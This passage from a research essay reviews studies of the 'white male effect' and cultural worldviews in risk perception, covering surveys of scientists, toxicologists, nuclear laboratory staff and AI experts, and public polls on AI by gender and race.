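This result is less decisive than it sounds because, once the marker is included, the coefficient for sex mostly compares egalitarian men with women of every outlook, including hierarchical women. Egalitarian white men averaged about 3.18, close to the 3.13 for all white women, which is why the gap seems to vanish. Among egalitarians alone, white women still scored about 0.14 points higher than white men. That gap is about half the 0.31 points or so found among hierarchists.

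In this sample, 68% of white men counted as hierarchical, meaning they scored above the median of everyone surveyed. Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, later attributed the effect to a narrower group, white men who are both hierarchical and individualist, who make up about a sixth of the population. It added that the effect is absent among hierarchical communitarians and, for environmental risks, among egalitarian individualists. The working paper's averages contradict this, with statistically significant gaps between white women and white men of 0.27 and 0.18 points in those two groups.

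### Guns and abortion

Survey answers about environmental hazards can't distinguish the cultural theory from simpler explanations, such as that white men feel safer than other people or enjoy taking risks. The researchers therefore also asked about two subjects on which the theory predicts a different pattern of fear.

Owning a gun might lead to an accident or a murder, but strict gun control might leave someone unable to fight off an attacker. The theory predicts that hierarchical and individualist men will worry more about being disarmed, because guns are associated with the roles of hunter, protector and father and with the virtue of self-reliance. On a scale where higher scores meant seeing guns as more dangerous, white hierarchical individualist men averaged 2.05. White egalitarian communitarians scored highest, with averages of 3.05 for men and 3.06 for women. Black egalitarian communitarians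 scored lower, at 2.73 for men and 2.80 for women. If people feared whatever they felt vulnerable to, white egalitarian men would not be expected to score near the top.

The explanation of the gender gap was more complicated. The gap remained when the researchers accounted for hierarchical white men, and also when they added individualist white men. It disappeared only when they accounted for both hierarchical white men and individualist men of every race. They had not predicted that Black individualist men would see guns as relatively safe, and afterwards proposed a reason those men might value guns.

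For abortion, respondents said whether they agreed that "Women who get abortions are putting their health in danger." The researchers expected hierarchists to see more danger here, and hierarchical women to see the most. They reasoned that easy access to abortion symbolises the declining status of motherhood compared with a career. Among white respondents the prediction held up well:

| | Hierarchical individualist | Hierarchical communitarian | Egalitarian individualist | Egalitarian communitarian |
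|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 2.55 | 2.77 | 2.19 | 2.32 |
| White women | 2.88 | 3.03 | 2.31 | 2.23 |

White hierarchical men, who worried least about pollution and guns, saw more danger in abortion than white egalitarian women did. This is the survey's best evidence for the theory, because it can't be explained by men being generally fearless or women being generally cautious. But the finding rests on a single statement, and some respondents may have agreed with it to express moral disapproval rather than a belief about health.

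The results for race did not fit the theory. Black respondents rated abortion as riskier than white respondents did, even after the researchers controlled for worldview (coefficient 0.17). In a follow-up analysis, strongly egalitarian Black respondents held more traditional views of gender than other strong egalitarians. The researchers suggested that some Black Americans defend traditional family norms in response to racist stereotypes about sexual behaviour, but acknowledged that this was conjecture. If researchers can name a threatened identity after seeing the results, the theory can fit almost any pattern, so predictions made beforehand deserve more weight. For a new hazard such as AI, the theory gives no predictions until someone specifies whose standing is at stake.

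### Later surveys of the white male effect

Kahan's group repeated the environmental part of the test at least twice. The Cultural Cognition Project (2012) asked a nationally representative sample of 800 adults about climate change. When the regression included only sex and race, white men stood out as unworried. When it also included worldview and its interactions, the low ratings came from white men who were hierarchical and individualist. New data from spring 2013 showed the same pattern. Kahan also predicted that these men would worry more than others about regulation that threatened their own roles, and reported that they did.

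Other researchers found a similar result in nine Gallup surveys from 2001 to 2010, using political conservatism in place of worldview. Conservative white men worried less about environmental problems than other American adults did. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the separate effects of ideology, race and sex, and for how much people worried in general. Once they controlled for ideology, white men as a whole differed only slightly or not at all from other adults.

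In the Gallup analysis, conservative white men did not worry less than others about a range of problems unrelated to the environment, as one would expect if they reject particular dangers rather than danger in general. This result comes from a separate team that asked different questions. But it also raises a difficulty, because the analysis found this pattern without measuring worldview.

### Worldview and political ideology

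Several of the worldview statements are about issues that political parties campaign on: free markets, redistribution, welfare and the women's movement. If the scales only measure how left-wing or right-wing someone is, "hierarchical individualist" is another name for a conservative.

The 2004 survey provides a partial answer, because its first regression already included ideology and party. Adding worldview reduced the coefficient for conservatism from 0.19 to 0.06 in absolute value. Hierarchy had the largest coefficient in the regression, at 0.27, and individualism had a coefficient of only 0.09. Being a Democrat still predicted concern, at 0.18. So the worldview scales contain information that two questions about politics miss. Two questions are easy to improve on, however, since a longer set of political questions would also measure ideology more accurately.

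The results on abortion are a better reason to use two dimensions. Perceived danger rose with hierarchy (coefficient 0.24) and fell with individualism (−0.12). Those two traits usually go together on the American right, so a single left–right score cannot represent their opposite effects.

Some later writers claim more. *Public perceptions of climate tipping points* repeats the view that worldview explains differences in perceived risk better than ideology, income or education does. But in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Cultural vs. ideological cognition, part 3*, Kahan himself disavows the idea that culture "dominates" ideology and says the choice between them is often a badly posed question. He treats answers to survey statements as visible signs of a disposition that no one can observe directly, so on his view ideology and worldview may be two imperfect measures of much the same thing,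 and the one that predicts better is more useful. This is a reasonable defence of the scales, but it gives up any strong claim that culture, rather than politics, causes the white male effect.

The risk questions also overlap with the worldview questions. The gun scale includes support for stronger gun laws, and the individualism scale includes the view that government interferes too much. Adding worldview to the gun regression raised the share of variation it explained from 27% to 40%, but some of that gain must come from measuring attitudes toward government in both scales.

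### Fatalists and other countries

*The lasting effect of the Romantic view of nature* summarises the usual version of Douglas's scheme, in which fatalists occupy the top left corner. They live under rules that others impose and have no strong group to support them, so they see little point in trying to reduce risk. Dake later wrote a scale for this outlook, with statements such as "Cooperating with others rarely works." Kahan's scales have no equivalent, and hierarchical individualists occupy that corner instead.

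Kahan illustrates his version with the cowboy from the Marlboro advertisements, who resents interference from the government but expects his wife, children and ranch hands to know their places. He adds that fatalism looks more like a personality trait than a shared way of life, and that Dake's first studies and Wildavsky's later writing left it out too. The cowboy is a believable figure, and about half the white men in the 2004 survey fell in his quadrant. But the survey supports Kahan's version of the theory and provides little evidence about Douglas's. It also can't identify people who agree that a hazard is serious but have stopped worrying because they think nothing will help.

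Douglas thought the scales felt distinctly American, especially in their picture of hierarchy, which draws on the history of race in the United States. Kahan suspected they would translate poorly and replied that researchers should write new statements for each country. Lord (2018), in *Cultural Worldviews and Risk Perceptions*, noted that the American scales perform less well abroad and developed a nine-statement hierarchy scale and a six-statement individualism scale for Britain. In a national survey of 1,533 people, the new scales broadly predicted perceived risk in the expected directions. The two dimensions may therefore apply outside the United States, but researchers who compare countries using the American statements could mistake a poor translation for a cultural difference.

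### Modest predictions and uncertain causes

In the environmental regression, adding worldview raised the adjusted R² (the share of variation explained, with a penalty for extra predictors) from 0.21 to 0.27. *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* describes this as an increase of nearly 30%, which is correct as a ratio but amounts to six percentage points. In the abortion regression, adjusted R² rose from 0.18 to 0.21. Part of the unexplained variation is noise, because the three questions on environmental concern measure it imprecisely. Given their reported reliability of 0.72, even a perfect theory could explain only about 72% of the variation in the scores, and the regression with worldview explains less than half of that.

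More recent tests have also found weaknesses in these surveys. Johnson, Swedlow and Mayorga (2020), in *Cultural theory and cultural cognition theory survey measures*, found that scales from both traditions had modest predictive power, though they did somewhat better among people who knew more about politics. Johnson and Swedlow (2020), in *Comparing cultural theory and cultural cognition theory survey measures to each other*, found that neither tradition's scales were consistently better at predicting whether a worldview would raise or lower perceived risk. Swedlow, Ripberger and colleagues (2020), in *Construct Validity of Cultural Theory Survey Measures*, found that scales from the older tradition predicted attitudes reasonably well, but that their statements generally represented the intended outlooks poorly, which makes it hard to say what a successful prediction confirms.

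In a survey of 410 American adults in June 2020, people with more individualist or hierarchical views tended to see less risk from COVID-19, even after controls for party. Individualism had a significant effect in 13 of 16 regressions, though two of those 13 were about how certain people felt rather than how much risk they saw. Hierarchy, the stronger predictor of environmental concern in 2004, had a significant effect in only 6. Which scale matters more evidently depends on the hazard.

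Each of these surveys questioned people only once, so they can't show that worldview causes perceived risk. Someone who grows up beside a refinery may first learn that pollution is dangerous and then conclude that business needs more control. Family, religion or news habits could also shape both sets of answers. Lord tried to test for a causal effect in an experiment on 594 people, reminding some of them of death and exposing them to egalitarian ideas. Neither their worldview scores nor their risk ratings changed. Because the treatment didn't shift worldview, the experiment could not test whether worldview affects perceived risk.

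Identity-protective cognition concerns people's motives as well as their beliefs. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein instead explained many public fears as errors of hasty or limited reasoning. Kahan and Slovic (2006) replied in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that worldviews influence experts as well as the public, and that a democracy should not simply dismiss popular fears as mistakes. The Cultural Cognition Project (2016) reports that in several studies the people who scored highest on measures of reflective thinking were the most polarised about climate change, fracking and concealed handguns. If haste were the main cause of disagreement, these people should have disagreed less than others.

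That result counts against carelessness as the main explanation, but it is weaker evidence that people reason in order to protect their group. Careful thinkers may also read more, and if hierarchists and egalitarians trust different newspapers and scientists, their views would diverge even if they read sincerely. Experiments that control what people read can distinguish these explanations better than a survey can.

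The anthropologist Steve Rayner disputed the assumption that a worldview belongs to a person. He argued that outlooks belong to institutions, and that people take them on at work and put them aside when they leave. Kahan doubts this, because people's opinions on subjects like climate change seem stable, but he proposed testing it by randomly assigning people to places such as power stations, universities and trading floors and seeing whether their views of risk change. Polling existing staff would not work, since people choose workplaces that suit them. He knew of no one who had run the experiment. If Rayner is right, where people work could affect their judgments of risk more than the outlook they had when they were hired.

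## Surveys of scientists and AI specialists

The gender gap in risk perception has usually persisted among scientists who know a good deal about the hazards in question. Researchers have studied these scientists to test whether specialist training or the choice of a career could close the gaps found in national surveys. Training might lead women and men to interpret the evidence in the same way, and a profession might attract people who already think alike.

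### Scientists and nuclear risk

In *Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists*, Barke, Jenkins-Smith and Slovic (1997) surveyed a large random sample of scientists in Colorado and New Mexico who belonged to the biological or physical science sections of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The men saw substantially less risk in nuclear technologies than the women did. Neither differences in scientific training nor attitudes toward nature and technology accounted for the gap. The national surveys adjusted for schooling, but this study is stronger evidence that the gap does not come from women knowing less science, because everyone in the sample was a scientist.

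Life scientists also saw more risk than physical scientists. The researchers found that field and gender had separate effects that added together, so women and men differed by about as much in biology as in physics.

### Toxicologists and chemicals

Toxicologists are a closer parallel to AI safety staff, because judging danger is part of their job. Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic published the first of a series of surveys of them in 1992. *Intuitive Toxicology*, a shorter version by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, reports that 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon, answered the same questions. Many residents thought even a small exposure to a cancer-causing chemical was almost certain to do harm, while the toxicologists paid much more attention to the dose.

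The later surveys give more detail about gender. In 1994, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1996) wrote to all 857 members of the British Toxicology Society and received 312 replies, two-thirds of them from men. *Evaluating Chemical Risks* reports that women were more likely than men to rate 27 of the 29 hazards as a moderate or high risk. The exceptions were workplace chemical pollution, where there was no difference, and burning fossil fuels, which slightly more men rated as serious. The researchers also report strong gender effects in the American, Canadian and European surveys.

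The British gaps between women and men were widest for nuclear waste and nuclear reactors, which most toxicologists don't study. In Canada, where 150 toxicologists replied to a similar survey in 1993, *Intuitive Toxicology II*, by Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, found the widest gaps for asbestos and breast implants, followed by chemical pollution. This seems to count against the idea, which the British results might suggest, that women and men agree more about hazards within their own expertise.

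Although the gap remained, the toxicologists rated risks much lower than the public did. About 80% of the British toxicologists had an average rating between 1.5 and 2.5 on the scale from 1 to 4, whereas white men in the 1994 American survey averaged 2.8. The two surveys covered different hazards, so the comparison is rough. Only 2.9% of the toxicologists, or about nine people, averaged above 3.0. Even if all nine were women, more than 90% of the women averaged 3.0 or below.

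Scientific American's *Why Do White Men and Scientists Tend to Downplay the Risks* says it is no surprise that scientists' views resemble white men's, since most scientists are white men. But the sex ratio can't explain much of the difference between the Canadian toxicologists and the public. About 77% of the toxicologists were men. If the gender gap is 0.3 points, as it was among white Americans, raising the share of men from 50% to 77% would lower the average risk rating by only 0.08 points. Yet members of the Canadian public were more likely than the toxicologists to choose "high risk" for 36 of 38 hazards, often by a wide margin. Neither the British nor the Canadian report compares racial groups, so they don't test the racial half of the argument.

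### Do women and men read the same data differently?

Two people who rate "asbestos" may have different exposures in mind. To get around this, the Canadian survey included results from tests of an unnamed chemical on male rats, female rats, male mice and female mice. Each toxicologist judged how strong the evidence of cancer was in each test. Slovic and colleagues found four predictors of seeing strong evidence across all the tests: being a woman, rating a second chemical as risky, seeing high risk in nuclear power plants, and disagreeing that people in authority tend to abuse their power.

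If this result is sound, the gender gap extends to how scientists interpret laboratory data, which would be more troubling for a technical field than a gap in general attitudes. But the four traits together explained only 16% of the variation, and the researchers found them with stepwise regression, which selects from many candidate predictors and often picks up chance patterns. In the British sample, which was twice as large, the researchers listed several correlates of seeing strong evidence, including years of experimental work, but did not list gender.

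Toxicologists of both sexes also disagreed widely with each other. The four tests came from the US National Toxicology Program, whose expert panel had published its conclusions. Only eight people in each country agreed with the panel on all four.

### The effect of an employer

Toxicologists in the surveys also said whether they agreed that if a study shows a chemical causes cancer in animals, "we can be reasonably sure" it will cause cancer in humans. The table shows the percentage who agreed, by type of employer.

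| Country | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| Canada | 42% | 58% | 56% |
| Britain | 30% | 39% | 35% |

Toxicologists in industry were the least willing to draw the conclusion in all three countries, although the difference was small in Britain. Neil and colleagues call this affiliation bias. "Bias" implies that the employer changed the judgment, but people with a relaxed view of chemicals may be more willing to work for a company that makes them. The jobs also differ. In Britain, university toxicologists did more research and those in industry did more product testing.

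Women made up 38% of the British respondents in universities but 23% of those in industry, so part of the apparent gender gap could reflect where people worked. By a rough calculation, that part is small. Across the three kinds of employer, about 35% of the women and 51% of the men worked in industry. If women and men with the same kind of employer answered alike, and people outside industry were 20 percentage points more likely to call a hazard serious, women would be only about 3 points more likely than men to do so. On the opinion questions that Slovic and colleagues singled out, such as whether waste incinerators harm the health of people nearby, women and men differed by at least 10 percentage points.

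### Two groups of mostly male scientists

A survey from 1993–94 tests more directly whether a mostly male group of specialists must be complacent about risk. It covered technical staff at four US national laboratories, including the nuclear weapons laboratories Los Alamos and Sandia. It also covered members of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group long critical of nuclear programmes. Among respondents with a master's degree or doctorate, 84% of the laboratory staff and 80% of the Union members were men.

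In *Public Perspectives of Nuclear Weapons in the Post-Cold War Environment* (Jenkins-Smith, Herron and Barke, 1994), the laboratory staff rated the risks of making, testing, transporting and storing nuclear weapons about half as high as the Union members and a national sample of 1,301 members of the public did. Although both groups of scientists were mostly male, only the Union members were about as worried as the public.

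*From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards* (Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith, 2006) used the same survey to separate what scientists believe about a hazard from how cautious they want regulators to be. It described three possible relationships between low doses of radiation and cancer. In the threshold model, doses below some level do minimal harm. In the linear model, harm is proportional to dose, and in the supralinear model, low doses do disproportionately large harm. Respondents chose the model they thought most likely correct, and then the model they wanted safety standards to assume.

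Among the laboratory staff, 70% thought the threshold model was the most likely, but only 28% wanted to base safety standards on it. Among the Union members, the figures were 48% and 16%. Leaving out those who answered "don't know", about half of each group chose a more cautious model for the standard than the one they thought most likely, and fewer than 1% chose a less cautious one. An AI safety team makes a similar pair of judgments when it estimates how likely an AI model is to cause harm and then decides how much evidence of safety to demand.

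Worldview helped to predict who became more cautious. Among scientists who believed the threshold model, each additional point on a seven-point egalitarian scale raised the odds of choosing the supralinear standard over the threshold one by about 35%. Political ideology had no significant effect once the researchers controlled for egalitarianism and other values. Whether a person came from a laboratory or from the Union also had no significant effect, which suggests that the two groups differed in their caution mostly because they held different values. This finding doesn't show where those values came from. Barke and colleagues think people join organisations they agree with, but that co-workers and the organisation's own interests may also influence them.

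Gender was not significant in these regressions either, but this is weak evidence that women and men were equally cautious. For the shift from threshold to supralinear, men's estimated odds were about 25% lower than women's. With so few women in the sample, the data are compatible with anything from 56% lower to 26% higher. The regressions also held egalitarianism constant, which would hide any part of a gender gap that comes from women being more egalitarian.

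### Pew's survey of AI experts

The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States between August and October 2024, and 5,410 members of the public that August. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a wide gender gap among the experts.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 63% | 36% |
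| Public: AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 22% | 12% |
| Experts: more excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 53% | 30% |
| Experts: AI will benefit me personally | 81% | 64% |

The gender gap in the expected effect on the country is 27 percentage points among experts and 10 among the public. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because so few members of the public are optimistic that there is little room for a gap. One correction is to assume that each group's optimism follows a bell curve and that people answer "positive" above a certain point on it. The standardised gap is then about 0.7 among experts and 0.4 among the public, so it is still wider among experts. As with the toxicologists, experts differ from the public in overall optimism by more than women differ from men. Women experts were considerably more optimistic than men in the general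 public.

Pew found its experts by listing authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences held in 2023 or 2024, then emailed invitations to an online survey to those who seemed to live in the United States. Respondents confirmed that they lived there and that their work or research related to AI. Pew could not correct for who chose to reply. In a survey of the public, it can give more weight to groups that answered less often, because it knows from official statistics roughly what share of adults are women, Black or college graduates. There is no such count of AI experts, so every reply counts equally and the percentages describe only the people who answered. If enthusiastic men and worried women were especially likely to take part, the survey would overstate the gap between men and women in the field.

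The mix of conferences also matters, because some were about research and development or business, while others covered social science, identity and ethics. Suppose that 65% of people from the technical conferences and 35% of people from the ethics and social-science ones were optimistic, whatever their gender. If half the women but only a fifth of the men came from the second kind, 50% of women and 59% of men would be optimistic. That difference would be a third of Pew's gap, even though women and men in the same field did not disagree. Unlike the 1997 study of scientists, Pew's headline percentages do not separate the effects of gender and field.

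The gender gap among AI experts is fairly well documented, but their views by race remain unknown. Pew could not test for a white male effect among them because too few Black and Hispanic experts replied for it to report their answers separately. McClain and colleagues attribute this to the makeup of the field. With 30 respondents, for example, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 18 points, enough to hide a gap as wide as many of those in the national surveys. Pew also interviewed 30 of the experts in depth to hear from people of different races and genders, but these interviews can't provide estimates for any group.

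Expected effect on the country also differs from perceived risk, since someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still think it has a serious chance of causing a catastrophe. Respondents who didn't answer "positive" may have expected an equal mix of good and bad, or been unsure. The experts' optimism about the country's future also doesn't reliably show how they would rate a particular danger. About 70% of experts and 66% of the public were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions. The experts worried much less than the public about job losses (25% against 56%).

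### When people choose a job because they are worried

Many people who publish papers on AI probably find it exciting, while AI safety work may attract people who find it frightening. If so, a survey of AI experts could give a wrong picture of safety teams, and the gap in the general population could give a wrong picture of both groups.

A simple model shows how much this kind of selection can shrink the gap between men and women. In the model, worry about an AI catastrophe follows a bell curve for each sex, with the average man at zero and the average woman 0.35 standard deviations higher, and only people who score at least 2 want to join a safety team. About 4.9% of women and 2.3% of men pass that cutoff. Among those who pass, women average 2.42 and men 2.37, so the gap falls from 0.35 to about 0.04. An all-male team from this pool would be almost as worried as a mixed one, and far more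 worried than the average woman. Women in the model are also about twice as likely as men to want the job, so a mostly male team would need another explanation, such as a shortage of women with the required technical background.

But people who worry a lot about one hazard may worry only a little more than usual about others. Among the Canadian toxicologists, ratings of nearly all pairs of hazards rose and fell together, but the typical correlation was only 0.22. Suppose worry about catastrophe and worry about biased decisions are related that weakly within each sex, and that women again average 0.35 higher on both. Among people who passed the cutoff for catastrophe, men would then average 0.52 on worry about biased decisions and women 0.80, so most of the original gap would remain. A mostly male team brought together by intense worry about catastrophe could therefore still see less risk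 in other harms than a mixed team would.

Some of the people most worried about AI may also turn down safety jobs at AI companies because they are unwilling to work for an organisation that is building the technology. The nuclear laboratories probably lost potential applicants for the same reason. An AI company's safety team may therefore be more worried than its other engineers but less worried than safety researchers who work elsewhere.

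Selection can even reverse a gender gap in attitudes to risk. Women tend to be somewhat more risk-averse than men: they more often prefer a sure outcome to a gamble of equal or higher expected value. Yet Adams and Funk reported in 2012 that women directors in Sweden were more risk-loving than men directors. Aiming for a male-dominated boardroom may be a bigger career gamble for a woman than for a man, so cautious women may drop out sooner than cautious men. The same could happen in technical AI work, although people who enjoy taking risks may still judge the danger accurately.

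## Public surveys about AI

Pollsters usually ask whether AI will be good or bad for society, or whether people feel more concerned or more excited about it. These questions mix perceived risk with expected benefit, as Pew's questions to AI experts did. Pollsters rarely ask people to rate how dangerous AI is, as Slovic and his colleagues did for nuclear waste and pesticides.

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults from June 2025. In the survey, 57% rated AI's risks to society as high, while 25% rated its benefits as high. Half felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021.

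Pew ran a later survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. The table shows, by gender and race, what effect people expected AI to have on society over the next 20 years. It combines figures from Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) and *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* (2026).

| | Negative | Positive | Equally both | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 36% | 22% | 30% | 12% |
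| Women | 43% | 11% | 31% | 15% |
| White | 43% | 15% | 30% | 12% |
| Hispanic | 36% | 18% | 29% | 18% |
| Black | 35% | 15% | 32% | 18% |
| Asian | 24% | 30% | 38% | 8% |

### Women and men

The gender gap in the older hazard surveys also appears in surveys about AI. More women than men expected AI to have a negative effect on society, and 68% of women thought AI was advancing too quickly, compared with 58% of men.

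Women and men differ more in how many are optimistic about AI than in how many expect harm. If opinions follow a bell curve for each sex, the difference between 22% and 11% among optimists corresponds to about 0.45 standard deviations, while the difference between 43% and 36% among pessimists corresponds to only about 0.2. This is another reason for caution about Pew's 27-point gap among AI experts, which compared the shares of women and men who expected a positive effect. The gap in perceived risk among those experts may be a good deal smaller.

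Women use AI less than men, but distrust of an unfamiliar technology explains little of their greater pessimism about it. In 2024, 39% of men and 28% of women said they had used a chatbot. By February 2026 the figures were 50% and 47%, but women were still more pessimistic. (Pew changed the wording slightly between the two surveys.) Men were still more likely to use chatbots every day, by 27% to 20%. Even if daily users were 30 percentage points less likely than other people to expect harm, that 7-point difference would account for only about 2 points of the gap in pessimism.

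Familiarity might matter in some other way, since more men (55%) than women (41%) had heard a lot about AI, but it doesn't reliably make people less worried. Kennedy and colleagues found that adults under 30 were far more likely than those over 65 to have heard a lot about AI, and also more likely to think it would make people worse at thinking creatively (61%, compared with about 40%).

The influence may also run the other way, with worry putting women off using AI. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) combines concerns about mental health, climate change, privacy and jobs into an index, and compares it with digital skills, education and occupation as a predictor of how often people use generative AI. Among young adults, the index was the second most important predictor for women but the fifth for men. Among middle-aged adults, it was the most important for both. These rankings don't establish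 that worry reduces use, because people who enjoy a tool may stop worrying about it.

*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) reports another survey of American adults, which measured concern about AI, support for developing it, the perceived balance of risks and benefits, and expected effects. Being a woman was associated with more negative answers on all four measures. No other demographic trait in the study was as consistently related to the answers, and neither political party nor identifying as white was related to any of them.

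### A different racial pattern

In the surveys of the 1990s, white respondents tended to rate hazards as less risky than people of colour did. But in Pew's 2026 survey, white adults were the most likely to expect AI to harm society. Pew reports that this pattern persists after accounting for gender, age, income and education, so it isn't just because white Americans are older.

Black and Hispanic adults were more often unsure than white adults. Among people who gave an opinion, 49% of white adults and 43% of Black adults expected a negative effect, which reduces the gap from 8 points to 6. Black adults were also no more optimistic than white adults, since 15% of each group expected a positive effect. These results do not justify concluding that the racial gap in perceived risk has reversed.

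How concerned Asian adults appear to be about AI depends on the question. Only 24% expected a negative effect on society, but about six in ten or more said AI was advancing too quickly, much like white and Hispanic adults. Evidently many people think AI will turn out well, or at least not badly, and still want it to slow down. Pew's estimates for Asian adults represent English speakers only, so they leave out many recent immigrants, who might be more or less worried.

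The Asian result has some precedent, since Taiwanese-American men gave low ratings to health and technology risks in the comparison published in 2003. The larger change is among Black Americans, and it also appears in answers to a different question. More than half of Black adults said AI was advancing too quickly, but this was the lowest share of the four groups.

Other American studies also found no greater worry among people of colour. Palm and colleagues found no relationship between worry and identifying as white. *From tools to thieves* (2025) asked people to describe AI through metaphors. Participants of colour, especially Black participants, reported more trust in AI and more willingness to adopt it than white participants. They also chose metaphors such as "genie" and "god" more often. Women in the study trusted AI less than men, so the gender gap matched the older hazard surveys,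 but the racial gap did not.

The kind of hazard may explain part of the difference. People of colour in the 1994 survey were much more likely to report serious environmental health problems where they lived, and a refinery or waste site first harms the people who live near it. Most uses of AI are not tied to a place in this way. But automated decisions about policing or loans can harm some racial groups more than others, and respondents may not think of those uses when asked a general question about "society".

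### Are white men the least worried about AI?

Testing the white male effect requires separate figures for white men, white women, men of colour and women of colour. Figures broken down only by gender or only by race don't usually show how these four groups compare, but Pew's provide some evidence against one possibility.

These figures imply that white men were not the group least likely to expect a negative effect. If they had been, they would have been at or below the 36% average for men. White adults as a whole were at 43%, so white women would have been at 50% or higher. Women as a whole were also at 43%, and about three-fifths of American adults are white, so women of colour would have been at about 32% or lower, which is below white men.

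So if Pew's percentages were exact, white men could not be the least pessimistic of the four groups. But ordinary sampling error could change this conclusion. If the true figure were about two-thirds of a point lower for white adults and two-thirds of a point higher for women, white men could tie for least pessimistic, and slightly larger errors could make them clearly the least pessimistic. The percentages don't show which group is most optimistic either. White men could be the most likely to expect a positive effect, but so could men of colour.

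Small samples make direct comparisons difficult. AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) reports the results of a June poll of 1,007 likely voters in separate columns for gender and race. The sample included 185 Black, 55 Hispanic and 65 Asian or other respondents. Only about 38% of the Black respondents were men, roughly 70 people, so a percentage for Black men would have a margin of error of about 12 points.

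Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* (2026) reports a poll in which 33% of nonwhite women said AI had personally harmed them, compared with 20% of all voters. They were among the groups most likely to say so, while the groups most likely to say AI had helped them were all subsets of men. This resembles the older pattern, but the question was about harm already experienced rather than danger to society. The article also picked out the highest figures from many subgroups, which tends to exaggerate differences. Together with the Pew results, the poll suggests that women of colour might report more personal harm from AI without being more pessimistic about its effect on the country.

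### Experience of discrimination

Satterfield and colleagues found that Americans who often felt discriminated against rated all 19 hazards in the study as riskier than others did. The worldwide evidence of such a link for AI is much weaker. The World Risk Poll's *People who have experienced discrimination have stronger views on AI* reports that, among people who said they had experienced discrimination over their race or nationality, skin colour or gender, 35% thought AI would mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years and 35% thought it would mostly help. Among people who had not experienced such discrimination, the figures were 32% and 33%.

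The main difference is that people who had experienced discrimination were less likely to lack an opinion (27%, compared with 32%). Among those who chose between help and harm, about half in each group chose harm.

The gap is wider in some countries than it is worldwide. In 16 of them, people who reported discrimination were at least 10 percentage points more likely than others to expect harm. In Norway, 26% of people who reported discrimination expected harm, compared with 14% of others. The figures were 26% and 15% in Denmark, and 21% and 11% in Sweden. Views of AI are favourable overall in all three countries. The Swedish result is consistent with the 2005 survey, in which people with foreign backgrounds perceived more risk than people born in Sweden.

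Some of the 16 gaps may be due to chance. If 150 of 1,000 people in a country report discrimination, the margin of error on the gap is about 8 points. The poll covers more than a hundred countries, so a few would show gaps above 10 points even if discrimination made no difference, though probably not as many as 16.

Discrimination is more clearly connected with worry about privacy. Among internet users who had experienced no discrimination, 42% were "very worried" about theft of their personal information, compared with 46% of those who had experienced one form and 54% of those who had experienced two or more. Such theft is a specific harm to an identifiable person, so people who have experienced discrimination may worry more about what others could do to them with data or AI, even if they don't have a lower opinion of the technology in general.

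### A path model of worldview and AI

In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022) used Kahan's approach to worldview to study attitudes toward AI. In spring 2021 they surveyed 3,524 US adults online, with quotas for age, gender, race and region, and 425 students finishing a graduate AI course at Georgia Tech. Most of the students worked in computing, but only about 12% worked directly in AI.

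The researchers measured individualism and egalitarianism with four statements each. They also measured general risk aversion, meaning caution about everyday risks, and techno-skepticism, with statements such as "I feel uncomfortable about new technologies." People then said whether they thought AI would benefit them and society, and whether it should be used, carefully managed and regulated by the government.

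A path model estimates several regressions together. In this one, values influence support for AI in two ways. The direct path runs from a value to support. The indirect paths run through perceived benefit: an individualist might expect to gain from AI, and support it for that reason. The total effect of a value is

$$\text{total effect} = c + a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2$$

where *c* is the direct effect, *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the value's effects on perceived benefit to oneself and to society, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the effects of those two beliefs on support. In an invented example, if *c* is 0.10, both *a*s are 0.2 and both *b*s are 0.25, the total effect is 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.20, half of it indirect. O’Shaughnessy and colleagues found a roughly even split of this kind for support for using AI. Perceived benefit had much less to do with whether people wanted AI managed or regulated.

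The next table shows the direction of each value's effect on support for using AI, compared with the usual finding for other new technologies.

| Value | AI, 2021 | Other new technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism | More support | More support |
| Egalitarianism | More support | Less support |
| Risk aversion | More support | Less support |
| Techno-skepticism | Less support | Less support |

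Earlier researchers attributed much of the worry about nuclear power and pollution to egalitarians, so egalitarians' support for AI was unexpected. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that the public may see automated systems as a check on human hierarchies. That is possible, but there are reasons to doubt that egalitarians did support AI more.

One reason is that each coefficient holds the other values constant. Suppose risk aversion has a coefficient of +0.10, techno-skepticism has one of −0.40, and the two correlate at 0.4. Risk-averse people would then support AI slightly less than others on average (0.10 − 0.16 = −0.06), despite the positive coefficient. Egalitarianism might work the same way. One of the techno-skepticism statements was that new technologies are more about profits than improving lives, which is an objection egalitarians might have to AI. Holding agreement with that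 statement constant removes much of the reason to expect egalitarians to oppose AI.

The wording of the scales may matter too. The researchers kept only positively worded statements because the full set gave unreliable scores in pilot surveys. People who tend to agree with any survey statement would then score high on both individualism and egalitarianism, and might also say they support AI. But the results changed only slightly when the researchers excluded the least attentive respondents, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

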